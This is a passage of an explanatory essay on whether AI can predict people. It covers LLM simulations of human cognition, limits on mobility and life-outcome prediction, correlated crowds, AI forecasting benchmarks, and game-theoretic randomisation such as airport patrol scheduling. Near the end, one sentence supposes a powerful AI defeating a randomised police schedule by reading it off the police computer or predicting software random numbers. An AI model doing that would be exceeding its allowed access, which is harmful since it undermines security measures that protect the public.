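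Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar problem in Centaur. They had it play a game of this kind, feeding its own choices back to it instead of a person's. Centaur predicted the next choice in recorded games better than plain Llama, but when it played alone it adapted more weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur failed to reproduce this, even though the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task using different measures, so the dispute is partly about which features of behaviour a simulation has to get right.

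An AI predicting what Ben will do tomorrow can use everything he did up to today. To plan around what he will do over the next month, it has to base each prediction on its own earlier ones, and Centaur was much weaker at this.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". A model that followed that order would have stopped matching people's choices. Centaur got worse but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when it was given only the list of past choices.

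Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices. If Ben usually repeats his choices, a forecaster who only wants to predict the next one should use that pattern. But the pattern won't show how he would respond to a change in the rules, and a model that makes little use of the rules can't predict his response either.

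Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues got Centaur to do things no person could. It recalled up to 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and gave reaction times of one millisecond, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*.

Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is unsurprising for a model this large to predict data full of statistical regularities, and that doing so explains nothing about cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning it supposedly captures in one task. These are fair objections to calling it a theory, but a system can predict people without explaining them, and *Not Even Wrong* itself suggests personalised prediction as a useful application.

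Within about a year, later models suggested that Centaur had missed a good deal that was predictable in some tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares it with smaller models trained in a similar way, on experiments that were not in their training data. In one experiment, where lower scores are better and guessing would score 1.39, Centaur scored 0.46 and a model a fifth of its size scored 0.25. These scores correspond to giving the real choice a probability of 63% for Centaur and 78% for the smaller model. The two models were much closer on four other decision tasks, with the smaller one ahead on two, level on one and slightly behind on the other.

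### Where people go

In 2010, Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues used three months of phone records from about 50,000 people to estimate how predictable their movements could be. They concluded that an ideal method could predict a typical person's location in the next hour 93% of the time.

The argument starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among 64 equally likely places has six. Entropy is much lower for a person who visits 64 places but spends most of their time at home and at work, especially if the order of their past movements helps predict the next one. Song and colleagues estimated that it is typically about 0.8 bits.

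Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person has *N* possible locations and an entropy of *S*, a method that is right with probability Π must satisfy

*S* ≤ *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1),

where *H*(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π).

To see why, suppose a forecaster guesses where Ben is and then learns whether the guess was right. This removes *H*(Π) bits of uncertainty on average. If the guess was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − Π, learning which of the other *N* − 1 places Ben is in removes at most log₂(*N* − 1) more bits. Together, these two steps reveal where Ben is, so they must remove all *S* bits of uncertainty.

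With 64 places and an accuracy of 93%, the right-hand side is 0.37 + 0.42, or about 0.8 bits. A higher accuracy would make it smaller than *S* and violate the inequality, so 93% is the maximum.

Nobody had achieved 93% accuracy, though. When Song and colleagues guessed that each person was wherever they usually were at that hour, they were right about 70% of the time.

The estimate also depends heavily on what is being predicted. People mostly stay where they are from one hour to the next. If Ben moves four times a day, guessing that he is where he was an hour ago is right for 20 hours out of 24, or 83% of the time, but it misses every move. Edin Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard corrected for this in 2017 by asking where people would go next, using location data from 604 people in Copenhagen. The estimated limit fell to 71%.

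Visits to new places are especially hard to predict. Andrea Cuttone, Sune Lehmann and Marta González found in 2018 that 20–25% of people's moves were to places they hadn't yet visited during the study. A method that chooses only among a person's past locations gets all of these moves wrong.

Other researchers questioned the calculation itself. In 2014 Gavin Smith and colleagues took into account that people can reach only some places within an hour, which lowered the limit by 11–24% at a resolution of about 100 metres. But in 2019 Vaibhav Kulkarni and colleagues reported that neural networks had exceeded the supposed maximum on real data. Fano's inequality is a theorem, so the entropy estimates must have been too high. Kulkarni's team argued that the usual method misses patterns that stretch over long periods.

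The 93% is an estimated limit, not an accuracy that anyone reached. Even if the estimate is correct, it applies only to a forecaster who knows nothing except where someone has been. An AI that could also read Ben's calendar would see his dentist's appointment and could predict his Thursday afternoon with less uncertainty, so an AI with better data might exceed 93%.

### How lives turn out

Predicting where a person will be in an hour is much easier than predicting how a child will be doing in six years. The best-known attempt at the second kind of prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020. It used data from a study that followed several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the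 families, they also released six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. Researchers then tried to predict those outcomes for the other half.

160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using complex machine learning. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, the best teams cut squared error by only about 20% for hardship and grades, and by about 5% or less for the other four outcomes. A 20% cut in squared error makes the typical error only about 11% smaller.

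A simple statistical model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams also tended to mispredict the same families, whatever method they used. Both facts suggest that better algorithms would not have helped much with this data. A modern language model might extract more from it, and about 2,000 families isn't many to learn from, but the missing information probably matters more than the method.

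To find out what was missing, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth and published the results in 2024. They separated the errors into two parts. In symbols, if *Y* is the outcome, *X* is everything in the data and *f*(*X*) is the prediction, then

average squared error = average of Var(*Y* | *X*) + average of (E[*Y* | *X*] − *f*(*X*))².

Prediction error comes partly from variation among people who look identical in the data and partly from not having learned the right average for them. Suppose a hundred children have identical records, their grades average 3.0, and they typically differ from that average by 0.6. A model that predicts 2.8 for all of them has an average squared error of 0.40, of which 0.36 comes from the variation among the children and 0.04 from predicting the wrong average. A model that had learned the right average would still have an error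 of 0.36.

### Which errors could more data remove?

Data on more people reduces the second part of the error, because the model can learn the averages more accurately. Data about more aspects of each person reduces the first, because the model can distinguish people who previously looked identical. Lundberg and colleagues found that the surveys omitted or poorly measured some of what set families apart. For example, if one of those hundred children has a neighbour who helps with homework every evening, a survey could include a question about it.

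Simile has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues, and its stated aim is eventually to simulate all eight billion people. But the published evidence behind it comes from about a thousand US adults who spoke English and agreed to a long interview. Data about everyone would help most with the people whom current systems predict badly. The Columbia twins, for instance, were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes.

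The right kind of data may matter more than the amount. Four fifths of each interview added only 2.3 percentage points to the accuracy of predictions on the survey, and the whole interview added nothing on the economic games. Records of past behaviour might improve predictions on the games, since people repeated their own choices more reliably than the AI predicted them. An AI that runs many people's devices, payments and conversations would have such records, but no researcher has published a test with anything comparable.

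Data collected when a child is nine, however extensive, can't include a parent's illness when she is twelve. This is mainly a problem for predictions made far ahead, because much less can happen in a day, and an AI that keeps collecting data can update its forecast when the illness comes.

More data about a person could remove some prediction errors, but not all of them. When people change their answer to a survey question within two weeks, part of the change may come from a bad night's sleep, which a wristband could record. But if a decision is so close that stray nerve impulses could change the outcome, even a complete record of the person's life up to that point would not be enough to predict it.

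## Are crowds and events easier to predict than individuals?

An AI that often mispredicts individuals can still predict a city's overall behavior accurately, because its errors about different people partly cancel out. They cancel out more when people decide independently.

If a million commuters each drive to work with probability 0.6 and choose independently, the share who drive typically varies by only 0.05 percentage points (one standard deviation). If instead any two commuters' choices have a correlation of 0.01, which is too weak to notice by watching just those two, the share typically varies by 4.9 points, about a hundred times as much.

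For *n* people who each say yes with probability *p*, with a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them,

variance of the share = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. The bracket equals 1 when *ρ* is 0 and about 10,000 when *ρ* is 0.01, because every pair of people then adds a little to the uncertainty, and a million people form about 500 billion pairs.

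By the law of large numbers, the average of independent choices tends to get closer to its expected value as the number of people grows. If the choices are correlated, the variance of the average never falls below about *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, however many people there are. Here *p* is the probability that each person makes a given choice, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's choices. At a correlation of 0.01, the average for a million commuters, or for all eight billion people on Earth, is about as hard to predict as the average for 100 independent people.

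### Where the correlation comes from

Shared news is the simplest source of correlation between people's choices. Suppose everyone has a 65% chance of driving when rain is forecast and a 55% chance when it isn't, and rain is forecast on half of all mornings. The forecast alone produces a correlation of about 0.01 between any two people's choices.

An AI that checks the forecast removes this correlation, because it can use whichever of the two probabilities applies that morning. Its predictions about Ben barely improve, since the average squared error for one commuter falls only from 0.24 to 0.2375. But its typical error about the whole city falls from 5 points to 0.05. Better information about shared causes can therefore make an AI much better at predicting crowds but only slightly better at predicting individuals.

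Markets link people who have never met. When share prices fall, some holders sell, which pushes prices down further and leads others to sell. But markets and queues can also make totals steadier. If the roads are jammed, some drivers switch to the train. And if 600 people want the 400 seats on the 7:42 train, 400 will sit down, even if nobody can predict which people they will be.

Imitation is harder to account for than rain because the shared cause arises within the crowd. People copy whoever happened to choose first, so there may be nothing to look up in advance.

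### The same songs, different hits

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in 2006 with an experiment called Music Lab. On its website, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads, so differences between the worlds had to come from chance and imitation.

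Different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by 52metro, came 26th among the people who chose without seeing download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. A song in that group's top five had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs sorted by popularity, the results were even less predictable.

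In every world with visible download counts, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among independent listeners. A forecaster could have predicted big hits without being able to name them. Similarly, Xu and colleagues say that researchers studying complex systems can often work out the statistical relationship between stimulus and response, but can't predict how strong the response to a particular stimulus will be.

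So even an AI that had measured everyone's taste in advance couldn't have reliably picked the winner. It could probably have done much better by watching the first few hundred downloads in each world and updating its forecast.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The result of a survey experiment should be easier to predict than a hit song, because participants usually can't see one another's answers. The result is also a difference between two averages, such as support for a policy among people who read an argument for it and among people who didn't, so individual quirks mostly cancel out.

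In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with about 105,000 participants and 476 measured effects. They gave the model the text participants had read and asked it to answer as many different kinds of people would. To predict the effects, they compared the average simulated answers across the versions of each experiment. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. It was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, so the model wasn't just remembering results. A model can predict averages this well even if, like the digital twins, it is poor at telling individuals apart.

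But the predicted effects were too large, which a correlation doesn't reveal. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the actual effect. Such predictions are good enough for choosing the best message, but not for deciding whether it is worth paying for. If the exaggeration were always the same, dividing by a constant would fix it.

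GPT-4's answers don't always match people's. In 2024, Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaijin Zhou repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. Where the original study had found no effect, GPT-4 produced a statistically significant one 72% of the time. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where one factor changes the effect of another. An AI would need to get interactions right to predict the combined effect of several measures on a city. GPT-4 is now very old, so current models may do better.

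Crowdfunding is a harder test, because backers can see what other backers are doing. In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models predict which of 30 US technology projects on Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising funds, so nobody could look up the answers. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order.

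The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster and 50% for guessing. The humans were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs. In rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, Gemini scored 0.74 and the humans scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Thirty projects is a small sample, and choosing the best of many models after seeing the results overstates its ability. But several other models scored above 0.60, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

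### The Brier score

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask about single events, such as whether a company will go public by March, and entrants answer with probabilities. The usual scoring method is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

If *p* is the best probability that anyone could give, the expected score for a forecast of *f* is

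(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

This is the same split as in the example of the children's grades. The forecaster's own error, (*f* − *p*)², is zero when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by giving their honest opinion. The rest, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance, however good the forecaster is.

### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasters are usually ordinary language models with a program around them that organises their research. The system from the company Cassi breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a similar system from FutureSearch whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system had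 read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the Pros gave, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won. Metaculus reported the results up to spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added the latest. The last column shows what each average score would mean for a single forecast.

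| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

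On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, called the AIs' earlier Cup results "more like exhibition results" than the results of stringent contests.

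ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions come from public data series and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty, then converts it to a new scale using the formula (1 − √Brier) × 100. Epoch AI explains that on this scale 100 is perfect, 50 is an uninformed guess and 0 is as wrong as possible.

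On 11 August 2026, Cassi scored 76.6 on the market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. That finding is consistent with equal skill but doesn't establish it.

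The human forecasts also date from July 2024, so the two sides answered different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

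A more serious problem is that the AI systems can see the market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, that a forecaster who simply submitted that price would score 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

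Much of the AI systems' accuracy on these questions may therefore come from the people who set the prices. This doesn't matter if the only goal is to predict events, but matching people on these questions doesn't show that an AI could have made the forecasts without them.

### How far are the winners from perfect foresight?

If an AI forecasts better than people, its own error, (*f* − *p*)², is smaller than theirs. This doesn't show how large *p*(1 − *p*) is, because nobody knows *p*. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A person who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and an AI that says 68% has one of 0.2104. The AI has removed almost all the error that anyone could remove, but its expected score is still far above the zero that someone who knew the outcome would get.

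On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price. A forecaster who missed by about 29 percentage points on every question would also score 0.083. Some of that error is probably bad luck that no forecaster could avoid, and some is ignorance, but the score doesn't separate the two.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary forecasters were far from the limit of how well events can be predicted. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that, 300 days ahead, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. If the best people can predict events five times as far ahead as ordinary forecasters, it would be a strange coincidence for them to be at the limit. If AI forecasting scores level off just above human scores while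 the models keep improving at everything else, the limit is probably close.

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if the planner took a given action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article thought AI systems were still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions.

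Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. The economy may be more likely to do badly if the opposition wins an election, but perhaps only because a bad economy helps the opposition win. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to separate cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real city.

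### Rare events and powerful people

Forecasts of averages are least useful when a rare event or a single person, such as Petrov, decides the outcome.

A good tournament record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.0100, only slightly worse than the 0.0099 expected for one who correctly says 1%. Under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, the penalty for a 0% forecast would be infinite if the event happened, but the event may not happen during the tournament. Among 100 independent events with a 1% chance each, there is a 37% chance that none occurs. If the true chance of each is 2%, there is still a 13% chance that none occurs, so a hundred questions can't reliably show that a forecaster who said 1% underestimated the danger by half.

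Forecasts about related events can also fail together. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But if all the forecasts rest on the same mistaken assumption, a hundred of them may be little more informative than one, just as a million correlated commuters are equivalent to only a hundred independent ones.

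Concentrated power also makes a group's outcome harder to predict. Suppose an outcome is a weighted average of many people's independent yes-or-no choices, and each person says yes with probability 0.6. If one person has half the weight, that person's choice alone contributes a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Adding another billion people doesn't reduce this uncertainty while that person keeps half the weight.

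Some powerful people are easy to predict because they want to be. The officials who set US interest rates usually signal their plans, since a surprise could upset the markets. Before they cut rates in September 2025, the market-implied chance of a cut was in the low 90s and superforecasters put it at 100%, according to Good Judgment.

A general planning a surprise attack tries to be hard to predict. No benchmark seems to score forecasts of such decisions separately, and the decisions are too rare for one to accumulate results quickly. An AI with an excellent record on elections and oil prices might be no better than an informed guesser at predicting what a secretive leader will do next week.

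## What can a model of an opponent achieve, and what does acting at random prevent?

A general planning a surprise attack loses if his opponent guesses right, so he has a reason to be unpredictable that Ben doesn't have on his way to work.

An *opponent model* is an estimate of how another player will act, based on their past behaviour or on assumptions about how they reason. The programs that beat people at poker and Stratego mostly didn't use one. They looked instead for strategies that are hard for any opponent to beat. A player with a good model can win more than a player using such a strategy. But an opponent who chooses at random can cap how much a player wins with any model, however intelligent that player is.

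### Counting, sorting and "she thinks that I think"

The ticket inspector and the fare dodger from earlier each pick the north or south gate every morning. The inspector wins a point from the dodger if they pick the same gate and loses a point if they don't.

The simplest model counts the opponent's past moves. If the dodger has gone north on 14 mornings out of 20, the inspector puts the chance of north at 70% and goes north. But Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, point out that a single count can't capture behaviour that depends on what happened before. A dodger who strictly alternates goes north half the time, so the count puts the chance of north at about 50% even though every move is predictable. The inspector could detect the pattern by keeping separate counts of what the dodger does after going north and after going south.

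Separate counts need much more data. If each observation can take *m* values and the model uses the last *n* observations, it needs up to *m*^*n* counts. The two players can choose their gates in four combinations each morning, so a model that uses the last seven mornings needs 4^7, or 16,384, counts. Collecting an average of one observation per count would take about 45 years. Some programs therefore keep counts for histories of several lengths and use whichever gives the most confident prediction.

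The inspector can learn an opponent's habits faster by sorting opponents into known types. Suppose the inspector has met two types of dodger, one that goes north 80% of the time and one that goes north 20% of the time, and thinks they are equally common. Each trip north multiplies the odds that a new dodger is the first type by four, and each trip south divides them by four. After three trips north the odds are 64 to 1, whereas the inspector would learn very little from a simple count of three mornings.

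This works badly if the true type isn't on the list. If the dodger tosses a fair coin and happens to go north on 51 mornings out of 100, the odds come to 4², or 16 to 1, so the inspector is 94% sure of the wrong type. Albrecht and Stone note that such beliefs can't reveal the mistake, because they only measure how likely each listed type is relative to the others.

The inspector could also reason about the dodger's reasoning. If the dodger goes north out of habit, the inspector should go north. A dodger who expects this goes south, an inspector who expects that switch also goes south, and a dodger who expects the inspector to go south goes north again. Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty face the same problem. Thinking further ahead isn't always better. If the dodger is acting from habit, an inspector who expects a switch goes south and misses them.

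Programs that reason this way usually stop at a fixed depth and assume that the player at that level follows a simple rule, such as tossing a coin. If the program has to consider several models of how the other player thinks, the amount of computation grows exponentially with depth. With five possible models at each level, six levels give 15,625 combinations. These methods also usually assume that the other player makes the best choice given their beliefs, which people often don't.

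### Matching pennies

The gate game is a version of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, while the other wins if they don't. Suppose the other player shows heads 60% of the time, independently each round. A predictor who always shows heads wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, gaining an average of 0.2 of the stake per round. In general, a player who shows heads with probability *p* can lose up to |2*p* − 1| of the stake per round on average.

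Against a fair coin, a superintelligence would average zero, and so would a pigeon.

Even the 60% player is hard to spot at first. In 100 rounds, a fair coin gives 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The biased player averages 60, only two standard deviations higher, and a fair coin gives at least 60 heads about 3% of the time. If a player shows heads with probability 0.5 + *b*, the expected gap reaches two standard deviations after about 1/*b*² rounds. For a player who shows heads 51% of the time, that is 10,000 rounds, or 27 years for an inspector who plays once a day.

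A more intelligent predictor can't shorten this by analysing the same record better. If the rounds are independent, the total number of heads contains all the record's information about *p*. The predictor would need another source of information, such as the player's face.

Searching for more complicated patterns also produces more false alarms. Suppose a predictor checks what the player does after each of the eight possible sequences of three choices. In 100 rounds, it gets about 12 observations for each sequence. If the player is tossing a fair coin, each set of 12 has a 15% chance of splitting 9–3 or more unevenly, and the chance that at least one of the eight sets does so is 72%.

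### What the minimax theorem guarantees

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a similar limit exists in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. This is the minimax theorem. Each such game has a value *v*. The first player has a mixed strategy that earns at least *v* on average whatever the second does, and the second has a mixed strategy that holds the first to *v* at most. If *x* and *y* are the two players' mixed strategies and *A* is the table of payoffs to the first player, then

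max over *x* of (min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*) = *v*.

On the left, the first player announces their probabilities and the second picks the best reply. In the middle, the second player announces first. Since the two values are equal, a player with the right probabilities loses nothing by revealing them, even to an opponent with unlimited intelligence, as long as they hide the result of the toss.

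The value itself may be terrible for one side, though. Suppose these are the payoffs to the stronger side, and the weaker side loses whatever the stronger side gains:

| Stronger side's action | Weaker side plays left | Weaker side plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 |

The stronger side gets at least 2 by playing A, so it doesn't need a model of its opponent. The weaker side does best by always playing right. If it tossed a coin instead, it would lose 2.5 on average. Drivers facing the barriers on the empty road are in the weaker side's position, because acting at random can't get a car through.

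Many conflicts lie between these two games. If a station has *n* gates and *k* inspectors stand at different ones, they have a *k*/*n* chance of catching a fare dodger who picks a gate at random. With ten gates, one inspector catches 10% of such dodgers, even if that inspector is superintelligent. Ten inspectors catch all of them. Against people who randomise well, an AI therefore gains more from extra inspectors than from better predictions, although its intelligence may help it recruit those inspectors.

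### People are bad at being random

Few people can randomise well in their heads. A common mistake is to switch too often, because long runs don't look random. Suppose a player shows heads exactly half the time but switches on 60% of rounds. Counting heads would not reveal this pattern, but a predictor who always bets on a switch gains 0.2 a round on average.

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that played matching pennies against people. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. If the player had reacted in the same way the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted that they would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random. Hagelbarger's more complicated machine won about 53% of nearly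 10,000 rounds. That lead is small, but chance alone would typically move the result only half a percentage point from 50%.

As with commuters, groups can look more orderly than their members. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) summarises laboratory studies in which the average over all players was often close to the equilibrium mix of moves, while individuals departed from it. Tennis players and footballers taking penalties, who practise and play for high stakes, come closer to that mix than the individuals in those studies.

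People also give themselves away when prizes are unequal. In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran an experiment with the same payoff ratios as this game, where the row player's prize comes first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

The $80 gives Row a reason to play top, but if Row does so more than half the time, Column does best by always playing right, and Row never gets the $80. In equilibrium, Row plays top exactly half the time, because Column could exploit any other frequency. Column plays left one time in eight.

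In the experiment, 96% of the people in Row's position played top. If an opponent predicted this and always played right, these players would average $10.40 instead of the equilibrium $18.75, and the opponent would average $19.60 instead of $15. Most of the opponents did predict it, and 84% played right, so even ordinary people can sometimes predict strangers whose past moves they have never seen.

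Rock-paper-scissors provides a better comparison of how well AI and people spot patterns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used data from 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against simple programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule nine times in ten, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the person's moves and played to beat the move they predicted. The researchers had language models play under similar conditions, and the strongest models won more often than people did, including against more complex programs, apparently by tracking more complicated patterns.

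In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), people easily beat a program that copied their last move, but a system built on GPT-4o, an older model, struggled against it. Both studies used opponents that followed simple rules, so they don't show how often a language model would beat a person who was trying to be unpredictable.

### Letting a device choose

People who are bad at acting randomly can use a coin or a random-number generator instead, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities. Foster separated these two problems in tests of six language models. In one task, the models had to choose a letter with a stated probability, such as one quarter. None could do it reliably unaided, and showing them their own earlier choices didn't fix this. With a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, they came close to the stated probability, because a model could,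 for example, pick the letter whenever the number was below 0.25.

In a game like Goeree and Holt's, though, most of the models remained exploitable even with the tool. Without it, all six went for the big prize as people do, choosing top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies when they reasoned before answering. Foster warns that copies of one model may share such habits, so an opponent who learns to beat one copy could beat the others too.

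Since 2007, Los Angeles International Airport has used a program called ARMOR, from Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to schedule police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. The program combines a model of the attacker with random scheduling. An attacker can watch the airport for weeks before acting, so the schedule is designed for one who knows how likely the police are to be in each place but not where they will be on a given day.

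Suppose a single patrol protects two terminals and stops any attack on the one it is guarding. A successful attack does 10 units of damage at the first terminal and 5 at the second. If the patrol guards the first with probability *c*, an attacker can expect to do 10(1 − *c*) damage there and 5*c* at the second. These are equal when *c* is two thirds, and the expected damage is then 3.3 wherever the attacker goes. If the patrol always guarded the first terminal, an attacker could do 5 units of damage at the second. If it chose by tossing a fair coin, the attacker could expect to do 5 at the first. Guarding the first terminal with probability two thirds therefore cuts the expected damage by a third compared with either alternative, even if the attacker knows the probabilities. Reducing it below 3.3 would require a second patrol or a stronger building.

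A powerful AI could defeat the schedule by reading it on the police computer after the program had drawn it. It could also predict the "random" numbers that ordinary software computes from a formula, if it knew the formula and the starting number. Hand-tossed coins are slightly predictable too. František Bartoš and colleagues reported in 2023 that in 350,757 tosses, the side that started facing up landed facing up 50.8% of the time. But an opponent who could see the starting side would gain only 0.016 a round from this. Devices based on quantum events are better still because, as far as physicists know, nothing measurable in advance determines the result.

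Ben could use such a device to stop any AI from predicting his commute, but he has little reason to, because a random commute would often make him late. Choosing at random does little harm only when the options are about equally good, and people usually prefer one.

### The risk in exploiting someone

To exploit an opponent's habit, a predictor has to depart from its own equilibrium strategy, which makes it predictable too. A predictor that always shows heads against the 60% player gains 0.2 a round on average, but if the player notices and switches to always showing tails, the predictor loses 1 a round.

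The other player may even show the habit deliberately to mislead the predictor. While the predictor is still tossing a fair coin, the player can show heads 60% of the time without losing on average, because every strategy averages zero against a fair coin. According to *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), a deceptive opponent can exploit models based on frequency counts. Shannon's machine had this weakness. Someone who knew its rule could react the same way twice in a given situation, then do the opposite as soon as the machine predicted a third repeat. Doing this in all eight situations wins every round in which the machine makes a prediction and half of those in which it guesses, or 75% overall.

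A predictor can limit the risk by exploiting the habit only slightly. If it shows heads with probability *h* (at least one half), it gains 0.2(2*h* − 1) a round on average against the 60% player and can lose at most 2*h* − 1 a round on average. The possible loss is always five times the gain. With *h* at 0.55, for example, the gain is 0.02 and the possible loss is 0.1.

More complicated games allow better trade-offs between exploiting an opponent and being exploitable. A *restricted Nash response* is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play as well as possible. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 moves the strategy from ordinary equilibrium play to full exploitation of the model. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that this method is equivalent to choosing the best reply to the model among strategies whose worst-case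 loss stays within some limit. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a six-card version of poker. Against one strongly biased opponent, setting *p* to one half earned 46% of the gain from full exploitation, with only 6% of the exploitability.

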